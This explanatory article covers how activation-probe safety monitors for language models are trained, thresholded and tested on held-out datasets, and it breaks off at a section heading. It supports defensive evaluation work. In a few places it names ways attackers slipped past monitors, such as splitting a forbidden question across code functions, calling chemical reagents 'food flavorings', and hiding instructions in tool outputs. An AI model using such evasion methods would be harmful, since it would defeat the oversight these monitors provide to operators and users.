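# Designing deployment-realistic transfer tests for white-box safety monitors

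## Internals-based monitors and what a transfer test must predict

A white-box safety monitor is a small classifier that takes a deployed language model's internal activations as input and raises an alarm when they resemble those of known misuse, deception or injected instructions. A black-box monitor, by contrast, has access only to the text that goes in and comes out. Developers train white-box monitors on labelled examples and usually publish scores from an in-distribution test, which uses new examples from the same sources. Users of a deployed model send prompts of other lengths and on other subjects, few of which are attacks and none of which are labelled. A transfer test imitates part of that gap by holding back examples that differ from the training data in some known way. How far its result carries over to unseen traffic depends on what the testers held back and what they want to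 predict.

### From activations to an alarm

A language model processes text as tokens, pieces roughly the size of a short word. For every token, each layer of the model computes a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes it to the next layer. These vectors, called activations, carry a lot of information about the text, but *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes them as opaque to humans in their raw form.

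A probe extracts one fact from them. The developer collects texts labelled 1 (harmful) or 0 (harmless), runs each through the model and saves the activations at a chosen layer, often one near the middle. A linear probe has one weight for each number in the vector, plus a constant, so the score of token $j$ with activation $x_j$ is

$$s_j = w \cdot x_j + b.$$

The sigmoid function, $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, maps a score to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$, but not the language model, until this value is near 1 for harmful texts and near 0 for harmless ones. It uses cross-entropy loss, which penalizes confident mistakes most. The vector $w$ is a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far an activation lies along it.

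Kale and Vishwanath (2026) point out in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* that a probe learns whatever separates its training examples, which may not be the property it is meant to detect. If the harmful examples happen to be longer, the probe can learn to detect length instead of harm. A feature that separates the classes in the available data but isn't the property to be detected is called a shortcut. A test set that contains the same shortcut cannot expose it.

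A prompt has many tokens and the monitor needs one score, so the developer must also choose a pooling rule. Suppose a prompt has 10,000 tokens, and 50 consecutive tokens carrying a harmful request score +8 while all others score −2. The mean is −1.95, which $\sigma$ turns into about 0.12, too low to raise an alarm. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that a mean-pooled linear probe missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of attacks inside very long prompts. Taking the maximum instead gives +8 and raises an alarm, but so would one stray token scoring +8 in a harmless prompt of the same length. A compromise is to average over a sliding window. With a 16-token window, the stray token's average is about −1.4, while the harmful request still reaches +8.

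*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) trains its probe using a 16-token window over the token scores. In deployment, an exponential moving average replaces the window. It mixes each new score into a running value, so only one number has to be stored. The probe must flag harm while the model is still writing, but the training labels apply to whole exchanges. If an exchange turns harmful halfway through, ordinary training would push the probe to give its harmless opening a high harm score. The paper therefore weights the loss towards the tokens that the probe scores as most harmful, so the opening contributes little to the loss.

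Attention pooling uses a second trained vector to set each token's weight based on that token's activation. A developer can instead skip pooling and score a single token, typically the last one before the reply. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) covers six such configurations, which differ in the tokens they use and in the layer, from 28 to 34. Someone could make any of these choices after seeing the test results.

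The last part is the threshold $\tau$. The monitor raises an alarm when $\sigma$ of the pooled score exceeds $\tau$. The default is 0.5, but a developer who cares about false alarms will usually set $\tau$ so that only a fixed share of a sample of harmless traffic, say 1%, triggers an alarm. Kramár and colleagues instead choose $\tau$ to minimise a weighted sum of errors on validation data, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic weighs ten times as much as a missed attack.

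### Who runs probes, and why

Internals-based monitors need little extra computation because they use activations the monitored model has already computed, whereas a separate language model that checks every message has to process all the text again. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A small checking model with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion per token. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) reports that a single-layer linear probe on the same Gemma model has 5,377 parameters. In a comparison the paper calls preliminary, the probe reached an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 86.9, against 69.9 for ShieldGemma, a guard model with 2.6 billion parameters.

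Google has put misuse probes into user-facing versions of its Gemini models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes probes, used across many products, that flag content that looks like an injected instruction in the results that tools such as web browsers return to the model. It also describes a probe that screens all Fable traffic for cybersecurity content and sends what it flags to a larger classifier. Activation probes form "Layer 0" of OpenAI's internal monitoring system, according to *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026).

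These probes mostly work as first filters, so a false alarm usually triggers a second check rather than a refusal. Cunningham and colleagues ran their cascade on production traffic of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month as a shadow deployment, recording verdicts without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and the two together would have refused 0.05%. The probe would be unusable if it refused 5.5% of requests by itself, but as a filter it reduced the compute needed for checking about fortyfold compared with running one large classifier on everything.

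### Error rates when attacks are rare

At a given threshold, a monitor has a detection rate, which is the share of harmful cases that raise an alarm, and a false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless cases that do. An analyst reading the alarms cares about how many of them are real, which also depends on how common attacks are.

Suppose one request in 1,000 is an attack, and the monitor has a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. Out of 100,000 requests, 100 are attacks, and the monitor catches 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless requests. So 90 of its 1,089 alarms, about 8%, are for real attacks. The table varies the two assumptions that matter most.

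| Attacks per 100,000 requests | False-positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 900 | 990 | 48% |

The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), on a family of safety probes for open models, gives pooled false-positive rates near the bottom of this range, at 0.01% to 0.02% for its best probes on benign responses. But the false alarms cluster in one dataset, Dolly-15k. A monitor's false-positive rate depends on the population it is tested on, so a pooled rate depends on how much of each population is in the pool.

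Detection rates have a different weakness, because measuring them requires knowing which cases were harmful. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports on a monitor that uses a short instruction, not a probe, to have the model assess the safety of the conversation after each reply. It flags 78% of potentially harmful conversations at a 1% false-positive rate. A conversation counts as potentially harmful if a stronger classifier flagged it, so misuse that escapes the stronger classifier does not count as a miss. It is hard to identify harmful cases much more reliably than this in unlabelled traffic.

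Researchers often avoid choosing a threshold and report the AUROC, the probability that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUROC is convenient for comparing papers because it does not depend on the share of harmful cases. However, it averages over all thresholds, while a deployed monitor uses one, usually set so that it flags very few harmless cases. If the scores of harmless and harmful cases follow bell curves of equal width whose centres lie 2.33 standard deviations apart, the AUROC is 0.95. A threshold that flags 1% of the harmless cases then catches half of the harmful ones, and a threshold that flags 0.1% catches 22%.

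### How traffic departs from the training data

Inputs change most visibly. Prompts get longer, conversations have more turns, and a new product brings new subjects and formats. Kramár and colleagues single out the shift from short to long prompts as hard for existing probes. Statisticians call a change in inputs covariate shift if the mix of inputs changes while the correct label for any given input stays the same.

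The share of attacks also changes, and most test sets contain a far higher share than any real stream of requests. If the attacks and the harmless cases each look as they did before, the detection rate and the false-positive rate stay the same, and only the share of alarms that are true changes, as in the table's first and last rows. For their cost estimates, Kale and Vishwanath assume that 1% of tool outputs carry an attack, which they note is higher than estimates for web pages and close to an estimate for résumés.

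A policy change can change the correct label for the same request. Anthropic's safeguards for Fable 5 were designed to block requests to find vulnerabilities in source code. The safeguards for Fable 5.1 allow those requests but still block the same work on compiled binaries. No held-out set with the old labels could have predicted the errors caused by this change, and the remedy is to relabel and retrain.

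New kinds of attack are harder to account for, because attackers look for whatever the monitor misses. Cunningham and colleagues describe attackers who split a forbidden question across the functions of a code file and had the model reassemble it, and others who had the model call chemical reagents "food flavorings". A random sample of past attacks necessarily under-represents new methods like these.

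Finally, the developer replaces the model. A text classifier can in principle stay in place, but a probe's weights are fitted to one model's activations, and a successor computes different ones. Cunningham and colleagues did their analysis with a probe on Claude Sonnet 4, but their production system uses one on Sonnet 4.5. A test of the old probe is therefore evidence about the training recipe, and only indirectly about the classifier that will run.

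In practice, these shifts occur together, but a held-out protocol, the rule for choosing which examples to exclude from training, usually isolates one or two of them.

### What a test can be asked to predict

A team deciding whether it can rely on a monitor needs to predict how many attacks the monitor will catch in use and how many false alarms it will raise. This is the most demanding prediction, because the test has to match both the kinds of future traffic and their proportions. An average detection rate over five held-out datasets predicts the future detection rate only if future attacks are split equally among the five types in those datasets, which there is no reason to expect.

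A test used to choose between candidate monitors only has to rank them correctly. A test set harder than real traffic lowers every candidate's score but may still rank the best one first. Cunningham and colleagues compared probes, text classifiers and combinations of the two on about 7,000 jailbreak attempts, all from red-teamers (people hired to attack the system) whose attempts were never in the training data. They tuned each combination's mixing weight on that same test set, which somewhat inflates the combinations' scores, though equal weighting did nearly as well for the best pair. A ranking becomes unreliable when one candidate relies on a shortcut that works on the test data but fails in deployment.

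A test can also be used to find where a monitor will fail. Such a test needs results broken down by type of case, and it need not resemble average traffic. In the same study, the developers had set the probe and the text classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. But the probe flagged a higher share of benign scientific requests than the text classifiers did. Developers can use this result to anticipate complaints from biologists, but not to estimate how many biologists will use the system.

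All three predictions depend on the monitor's ranking of cases and its threshold, which can transfer separately. AUROC measures the ranking, or whether harmful inputs still score above harmless ones in the new setting. In the bell-curve example, suppose every score drops by one standard deviation in a new application. The AUROC stays at 0.95, but the old threshold flags 0.04% of harmless cases instead of 1% and catches 16% of attacks instead of 50%. If the scores rise by the same amount, the old threshold catches 84% of attacks and flags 9% of harmless cases.

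Real monitors drift in this way. Cunningham and colleagues set two generations of text classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat traffic, but on production traffic the classifiers refused 0.073% and 0.038%. Kale and Vishwanath trained a simple text filter on some simulated applications and tested it on others. With a threshold set to flag 1% of the new application's normal tool outputs, the filter caught 87% of the attacks that had fooled the agent. With the threshold from the training applications, it caught 38%. Their activation probe caught 74% with the new application's threshold and 82% with the training threshold, which suggests that the training threshold was the lower of the two.

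A threshold that fails to transfer is fairly easy to repair, because resetting it takes ordinary traffic and no examples of attacks, although a very low false-positive rate requires a large sample. The traffic can include a few attacks. If one request in 1,000 is an attack, the top 1% of scores is still at least nine-tenths harmless. But if one in 100 is an attack, with a good monitor that top 1% may be mostly attacks, and the new threshold will be much too high. If the monitor doesn't reliably rank attacks above harmless requests, moving the threshold only trades missed attacks for false alarms, and the developer needs different training data or a different probe.

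## Leaving out whole domains in domain-generalization research

Researchers in computer vision and medicine faced the problem of unfamiliar data years before anyone used probes on language models. Their field, domain generalization, studies classifiers that learn from several sources of data and must then work on a new one. The standard test is to train on all but one source and measure performance on the one left out. The data are mostly photographs, tissue slides and product reviews, but the same statistics apply to probes, and results can be misleadingly good in the same ways.

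### Domains as draws from a population

Each domain $d$, such as a hospital, has its own probability distribution $P_d$ over inputs $x$ and labels $y$. A developer has labelled examples from $K$ domains and wants a classifier $f$ that works on domain $K+1$, from which the developer has no examples, labelled or unlabelled. *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods* (2022) credits Blanchard and colleagues with the first analysis of this problem, in 2011, and most of the later theory uses their formulation.

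Nothing links the new domain to the old ones unless the developer assumes something. The usual assumption is that there is a population of domains, with distribution $Q$, and that the $K$ training domains and the new one are all random draws from it. The aim is then a low value of

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{d\sim Q}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_d}\,[\ell(f(x),y)],$$

where $\ell$ is the penalty for a wrong prediction. The inner average runs over the examples in one domain and the outer one over domains. A million more slides from the same five hospitals help only with the inner average. For the outer one, the sample size is still five.

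Under this assumption, each training domain can stand in for the new one. The developer trains $K$ classifiers, each without a different domain, tests each on the domain it missed, and averages the results. The average has a slight pessimistic bias because the final classifier will learn from one more domain than any of the $K$ did. A random split of the pooled data instead estimates performance on new examples from old domains, because the training set includes other examples from every test example's domain.

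Leaving out whole domains has the disadvantage of high variance, which is easy to underestimate. PACS is a popular dataset of about 10,000 images in four styles. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) left out each style in turn and reported accuracies of 97.8% on photos, 88.1% on art, 79.1% on sketches and 78.0% on cartoons. It gives the average as 85.7%, with a standard error of 0.5 points. But that error comes from repeating the study three times on the same four styles, so it covers only the randomness of training and data splitting. If the four were a random sample of styles, the spread between them would imply a standard error of about 4.6 points, and a 95% prediction interval for a fifth style would start at about 53%. This calculation is rough because it uses only four results and the classifiers share training data. The leave-one-dataset-out averages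 for malicious-prompt probes have the same weakness.

Deployed traffic also violates the assumption that domains are drawn independently and at random from a fixed population. Researchers publish the data they can collect, so public datasets are not a random sample, and some reuse examples from others. The population changes over time, which is why some benchmarks split their data by date. Attackers choose their domains rather than drawing them at random. *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods* mentions two other lines of theory that come closer to this situation. One tries to bound the error on the worst domain. In the other, an adversary picks each new domain, but only from mixtures of a fixed set of domains, whereas someone inventing a new jailbreak is not limited to such mixtures.

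The formal problem is in one respect harder than the real one, because it allows no data from the new domain, whereas the operator of a monitor soon has plenty of unlabelled traffic. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz treat the case with unlabelled data as domain adaptation, a separate problem with its own methods.

### DomainBed and the choice of a model

By 2020 the field had produced dozens of algorithms, which their inventors had tested on different datasets and under different rules. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a testbed, DomainBed, and ran nine algorithms on seven image datasets under identical conditions. They focused mostly on how researchers choose among models trained with different settings, such as the learning rate, without seeing the test domain. Many earlier papers had skipped over this step. Some did not describe the selection method, which left open the possibility that researchers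 had used the test data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that an algorithm without a selection rule is incomplete.

The study compared three rules for choosing settings. Only that choice differed, and the final test was always on a domain left out of training.

With *training-domain validation*, the developer sets aside part of each training domain, pools these parts and picks the model with the highest accuracy on them. This assumes that the test domain resembles the training domains. *Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation* repeats the outer test inside the training data. The developer holds out each training domain in turn, picks the settings with the best average accuracy on the held-out domains and retrains on all the training domains. This relies on the population-of-domains assumption. The *oracle* rule picks the model that does best on validation data from the test domain itself. Gulrajani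 and Lopez-Paz do not consider it a valid benchmarking method. They evaluated each algorithm on the test domain only 20 times, once per choice of settings, and ask researchers who use an oracle to disclose it.

The table gives average accuracies in percent. Plain training (empirical risk minimization) minimizes the average error over all training examples, regardless of domain. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for features on which the same linear classifier is best in every domain.

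| Selection rule | Plain training, all seven datasets | Best algorithm, all seven | Plain training, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 67.0 | 67.2 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.8 | 64.7 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Oracle | 68.9 | 69.4 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

No algorithm beat plain training by more than one point on average under any selection rule. Plain training also beat the best published results on four datasets, scoring 67.5% against 65.5% on Office-Home, for instance. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this to a larger network, more varied training images and careful tuning, and say other algorithms might gain from the same changes. Much of the earlier methods' apparent advantage therefore came from weak baselines, though the result doesn't refute the methods themselves.

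The two right-hand columns show how much using test data to select a model can change the result. Colored MNIST contains handwritten digits in two classes. The correlation between colour and class varies in strength across domains, and in one domain it reverses. IRM was designed to handle this kind of shortcut. It beats plain training by 11.7 points with oracle selection but trails it by 0.2 points with training-domain validation. Both selection rules were applied to the same 20 training runs. A researcher who tuned on the test domain would therefore have reported a solution that nobody could have found without test-domain labels.

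Choosing a probe's layer or pooling rule by its score on the held-out dataset is oracle selection too.

Leave-one-domain-out selection did worst, even though it best matches the theory. But 2.5 points of its 3.2-point deficit against training-domain validation come from Colored MNIST. That dataset has only three domains, so holding out one for testing and another for validation leaves just one for training. On the other six datasets, plain training averages 68.7% with leave-one-domain-out selection and 69.5% with training-domain validation.

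The comparison has held up for six years. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) counts 14 algorithms in the later version of DomainBed and repeats DomainBed's conclusion that earlier gains came largely from inconsistent evaluation. In *HAROOD*, Lu, Zhu and Wang (2026) tested 16 methods on wearable-sensor data with two selection rules and again found that no method was consistently best.

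A newer worry is about the pretrained networks that researchers start from. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, note that benchmark results rose dramatically once methods built on networks pretrained on web-scale data, and ask whether the methods themselves have improved. Yu (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, had already proposed dropping supervised pretraining from the tests and using several test domains instead of one. Probe researchers can't drop pretraining, because a probe always sits on a pretrained language model, and that model may well have been trained on the public dataset that the probe's developer is holding out.

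### WILDS and real boundaries between domains

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz doubted that some of their datasets were realistic, since anyone who needs to classify cartoons can label a few. They suggested hospitals and cities as better domains. A few months later, *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) introduced ten datasets with divisions of that kind. In Camelyon17, a model must detect tumour tissue in slides from a hospital absent from its training data. In iWildCam, it must identify animals in photos from new camera traps, and in Py150, it must complete code from new repositories.

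| Dataset | Held-out unit | Measure | In-distribution | Held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | Hospital | Accuracy | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| iWildCam | Camera | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Py150 | Code repository | Accuracy on class and method names | 75.4 | 67.9 |
| GlobalWheat | Country | Accuracy | 63.3 | 49.6 |

For Amazon product reviews, Koh and colleagues treat each user as a domain and report accuracy for the user at the 10th percentile as well as the average. Average accuracy was 71.9%, but for the user at the 10th percentile it was 53.8%. A monitor could have the same problem if a few customers trigger most of its false alarms.

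These drops are larger than a typical shift would cause, because Koh and colleagues included only datasets where performance dropped substantially. They also tried splitting Amazon reviews by product category and date, and Yelp reviews by user and date, but many of those shifts reduced performance only slightly.

A score can also drop because the test data are harder, whether or not there is a shift. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, for example, and dense wheat is harder for any classifier to count. To separate the two causes, Koh and colleagues added some data from the test regions to the training set, kept the set's size roughly constant, and tested on the remaining data from those regions. The GlobalWheat row uses this comparison, so both of its scores are for the same kind of field and the gap of 13.7 points comes from the shift. In a dataset of police stops in New York, classifiers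 did worse for some racial groups and locations, but training specifically on those groups did not help, which suggests that the drop came from noisier data rather than the shift.

The check takes little compute for probes. When a probe does badly on a held-out dataset, its developer can train a second probe on half of that dataset and test it on the other half. If the second probe also does badly, more varied training data won't fix the problem. The labels may be unreliable, or the activations may not carry the information in a form that the probe can use.

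Plain training did well here too. On the new hospital it scored 70.3%, against 59.5%, 64.2% and 68.4% for three algorithms designed to cope with shifts. The one clear exception was CivilComments, a set of online comments with toxicity labels, where the difficult groups are rare in the training data but not absent. Group DRO, an algorithm that gives extra weight to the group with the highest loss, raised accuracy on the worst group from 56.0% to 70.0%. Developers can correct for groups they know are rare much more easily than for a domain nobody has seen.

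WILDS and DomainBed disagree on model selection. Koh and colleagues chose their models on validation domains separate from both the training and test domains, such as a third set of cameras. This worked at least as well as choosing on the training domains. They suspect the number of domains explains the difference, since iWildCam has 323 cameras while most DomainBed datasets have a handful of very different domains. Probe studies with five or ten datasets are closer to DomainBed.

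### Whether ordinary scores predict held-out ones

Held-out tests would matter much less if in-distribution scores predicted their results. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found that they often do. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on shifted data. After a transformation of both axes, the points fell close to a straight line:

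$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy}_{\text{out}}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy}_{\text{in}}) + b,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. The line explained 99.7% of the variance for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and a later re-creation of it. For satellite images from later years it explained 98.4%. Changing the size of the training set or the length of training moved a model along the line but not off it.

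A model on this line can have different accuracy on familiar and new data. With $a=1$ and $b=-1$, for example, a model with 95% accuracy on familiar data would get 74% on the new data, and one with 99% would get 91%. The models keep the same ranking, but predicting their accuracy on the new data requires first testing some models on labelled data from the new domain. So an in-distribution score can at best help a developer choose between monitors.

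On Camelyon17, accuracy on the familiar hospitals did not reliably predict accuracy on the new one. Models that scored 95% on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95% on the new one. The spread remained when Miller and colleagues averaged each model over ten training runs.

In some real datasets, the relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution performance reverses. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, report cases where a model has to give up some accuracy on familiar data to do well on new data. In these cases, researchers who select models by in-distribution score will discard the ones that do best on new data and miss the pattern. This is an objection to training-domain validation, the selection rule that performed best in DomainBed.

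Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that mislabelled training data and many irrelevant features can together be enough to cause this. For linear classifiers, they prove a lower bound on the error after the shift. Roughly, a classifier that fits wrong labels has to distinguish those examples from the correctly labelled ones, and it can use irrelevant features to do so. These features cause little harm until their distribution changes. Linear probes look vulnerable because they have thousands of weights and often learn from imperfect labels, but the theorem covers a simplified model and doesn't establish how often the problem occurs in practice.

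How reassuring the straight lines are depends on what the datasets contain. A standard example, also used in Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, is a classifier that recognizes cows by the grass around them. If the held-out photos also show cows on grass, the shortcut still works, and the model that uses it best scores highest on both sets. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) work out the conditions a shift must meet to expose reliance on shortcuts. The straight line disappears under those conditions. Most of the leading datasets they audited still show the line, so they conclude that those datasets are wrong for testing robustness to shortcuts.

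This conclusion applies only when the shortcut fails in deployment. If the shortcut still works on a product's traffic, it does no damage there, and a benchmark on which in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy fall on a straight line is a fair test for that product. This is less safe to assume for misuse monitors than for most classifiers, because an attacker who discovers the shortcut has every reason to break it.

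Pooling held-out examples can also produce the correlation between familiar and held-out accuracy. Suppose a shortcut works for 90% of the held-out examples and misleads on the other 10%. Model A uses it and gets 96% of the first group right but only 40% of the second. Model B ignores it and gets 90% and 80%. The pooled accuracies are 90.4% for A and 89% for B, so A scores higher, just as it would on familiar data. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the correlation in standard benchmarks can come from averaging over examples that have little in common. Scoring each type of held-out attack separately would reveal the difference between A and B.

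Tests built specifically around shortcuts rank methods inconsistently. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) found a negative correlation between method rankings on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds against altered backgrounds, and NICO++, another image benchmark, so methods that do well on one tend to do badly on the other. Worst-group accuracy averaged 78.4% on Waterbirds and 37.8% on NICO++, with a similar spread between methods, so saturation does not explain the difference in rankings. A developer who picks a method by its result on one such benchmark may be picking one that does poorly on another.

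### When the source gives away the label

Leaving out a domain doesn't test for every shift between domains. Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, study what they call provenance shift, in which the sources stay the same but the share of positive examples in each source changes. In one of their examples, a system looks for mentions of substance abuse in clinical notes. One clinic's training notes were selected because they were likely to contain such mentions. Once the system is in use, the same clinic sends all its notes, and the system overestimates substance abuse because it has learned to recognize the clinic.

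They measure the link between source and label by

$$\log\alpha = \log\frac{P(Y=1\mid Z=1)}{P(Y=1\mid Z=0)},$$

where $Y$ is the label and $Z$ the source. If 80% of the notes from one source are positive and 20% from an equally large second source, $\alpha$ is 4 and $\log\alpha$ about 1.39. A classifier that recognizes only the source is right 80% of the time. If the two rates then swap, $\log\alpha$ becomes −1.39 and the same classifier is right 20% of the time.

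Many collections of training data for monitors take attacks from one dataset and harmless prompts from another, which is a more extreme form of this problem. Then $\alpha$ is infinite or zero, and a probe can get a perfect score by recognizing which dataset a prompt came from. This is a realistic danger, because neural networks can identify an image's source dataset with high accuracy. A leave-one-dataset-out test will reveal the fault only if the held-out dataset contains both classes or if its style misleads the probe.

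Tan and colleagues created shifts of increasing strength in text datasets and compared 19 training methods. Plain training failed under these shifts, and so did oracle selection, which uses the test data to choose a model. Removing the link between source and label from the training data remained a strong baseline. For a monitor, that means collecting harmless and harmful examples in the same proportions from each source. It also means recording where each example came from, because it is mathematically impossible to identify a shift in a source that was not recorded and left no proxy.

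### Leaving out a hospital

Medical researchers call a test on another institution's patients external validation. On Camelyon17, the in-distribution score overestimated accuracy at the new hospital by 22.9 points. The held-out score avoids that bias, but it varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 6.4 points. It also comes from a single hospital, so it can't be used to estimate how much hospitals differ from one another.

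A model can score low at a new hospital because it is poor or because the patients are different. Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, argue that a single score mixes these two causes, and that its meaning depends on where the model will be used. Failures on unusual patients at the new hospital matter less if doctors will use the model only at the original hospital than if they will use it at the new one.

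The method scores how similar each external patient is to the original hospital's patients. It trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses data and then reconstructs them, on that hospital's records. The autoencoder reconstructs records less accurately when they differ from its training data, so a large reconstruction error marks a patient as dissimilar. The method then measures the prediction model's performance separately for similar and dissimilar patients.

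Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested models on Dutch registry data on deaths after a heart-valve procedure. Some models with poor overall results performed as expected in certain subgroups once the researchers had accounted for differences between patients. Others looked acceptable overall but had clinically relevant weaknesses in particular subgroups. A monitor's developers could similarly divide a held-out dataset by how closely its prompts resemble the training prompts. A probe that fails on the half most similar to the training prompts has a more basic defect than one that fails only on the rest.

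### Predicting performance without labels

All these tests need labelled examples from the held-out domain, but deployed traffic has no labels. Several methods try to estimate accuracy without labels for the new inputs. Average thresholded confidence uses labelled data from the old domain to set a confidence threshold. If the model is right on 90% of those examples, the threshold is the confidence level that 90% of them exceed. The share of new examples above the threshold is the estimate of the new accuracy. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) instead uses the rate at which pairs of models give the same answer. Measuring agreement requires no labels, and where accuracies follow a straight line, agreement tends to follow one too.

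*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten such methods with 1,444 trained models on 29 shifted datasets. Most worked well on artificial image corruptions, such as added noise, the kind of shift earlier papers had mainly tested. They generally failed on natural shifts.

There has since been progress on a restricted problem. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) presents MOVAL, a tool that adjusts the model's confidence separately for each class and combines several measures of confidence. It cut the estimation error by 43% in real-world classification tasks. Adjusting each class separately matters when one class is rare. If one request in 1,000 is an attack, a monitor that never raises an alarm is 99.9% accurate, so only an estimate for the attack class is useful. But Li and colleagues deal mainly with changes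 in how the data were acquired, such as a different scanner. They learn the adjustment from labelled data in the old domain and assume that it still holds in the new one.

Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Suppose a monitor flags 100 requests, all of them real attacks, and lets through another 100 that ask about food flavorings. If cooks sent the second 100, the monitor's detection rate is 100%. If attackers sent them, using the same words as a code for chemical reagents, the rate is 50%. The text, activations and scores are identical in both cases, so any method that uses only these must give the same estimate for both.

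The false-positive rate is easier to estimate than the detection rate, because attacks are rare. If a monitor flags 1% of all traffic and its operator is confident that at most 0.1% of traffic is attacks, the false-positive rate must be between about 0.9% and 1.0%. The same information is consistent with any detection rate from 0% to 100%.

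## Malicious-prompt probes tested on a dataset left out of training

Public collections of attack prompts differ in format, length and style. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026), of the AI-agent security company Zenity, treated each collection as a domain and tested malicious-prompt probes on it after training them on the others. The probes were nearly perfect on familiar datasets and much worse on unfamiliar ones, though the size of the drop varied widely between datasets.

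### The test and its results

Fomin collected about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, from 18 public datasets. The malicious prompts include direct requests for harmful content (AdvBench, HarmBench) and jailbreaks, which disguise such requests with role-play or other framing (WildJailbreak). BIPIA, LLMail and InjecAgent contain instructions hidden in emails, documents or tool outputs, and Mosscap contains attempts to extract a password. The harmless prompts include Enron's corporate emails and general questions from Dolly and OpenOrca. Fomin merged the smallest dataset into Mosscap, leaving 17 for the test.

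The main probe is a logistic regression on the final-layer activations of Llama-3.1-8B, an open Meta model, at the last token of the user's message. Its AUROC was 0.996 in five-fold cross-validation, which splits the pooled prompts at random into five parts and tests on each in turn. Fomin then trained 17 probes, each with a different dataset left out, and scored every prompt with the probe that was not trained on its dataset. The AUROC fell to 0.912, which means the share of pairs in which a harmless prompt scored higher than a malicious one rose from 0.4% to 8.8%.

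Between cross-validation and testing with a dataset left out, the AUROC fell from 0.999 to 0.920 on Gemma-3-27B, from 0.998 to 0.845 on Qwen-3.5-4B and from 0.998 to 0.829 on Qwen-3.5-2B. The gaps ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. Cross-validation scores did not predict which models would do badly. Llama had the lowest cross-validation score of the four models but the second-highest score with a dataset left out.

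Part of the gap may come from how Fomin calculated it. Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only one class and so have no AUROC of their own. Fomin pooled the scores from all 17 probes into one ranking, which compares a HarmBench prompt scored by one probe with a Dolly prompt scored by another. If the probes use different scales, the pooled AUROC falls even when each probe ranks its own test set well. A deployed monitor is a single probe and doesn't have this problem. Even without pooling, though, average accuracy on five datasets that contain both classes was 12.5 points lower than in cross-validation.

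The average also covers large differences between datasets. At a threshold of 0.5, the Llama probes detected 98.9% of InjecAgent attacks and 42.8% of HarmBench prompts. They raised false alarms on 0.4% of Dolly prompts and 17.4% of Enron emails. Results on one model also did not carry over to another. The Qwen-3.5-2B probe detected none of the InjecAgent attacks.

Fomin also compared the probe with two text classifiers from Meta, setting its threshold to match each one's false-positive rate on the harmless datasets. At Llama Guard's rate of 3.0%, the probe caught more hidden instructions than Llama Guard (60% vs. 27%) but fewer direct harmful requests (64% vs. 97%). At PromptGuard 2's rate of 0.4%, the probe caught fewer hidden instructions than PromptGuard 2 (21% vs. 37%) and fewer password extractions (12% vs. 100%). Fomin needed the probe's scores on the left-out harmless datasets to match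 these rates. A developer without that data would have to guess the threshold, and the best threshold varied from 0.01 to 0.73 between datasets.

### Predicting the result on one more dataset

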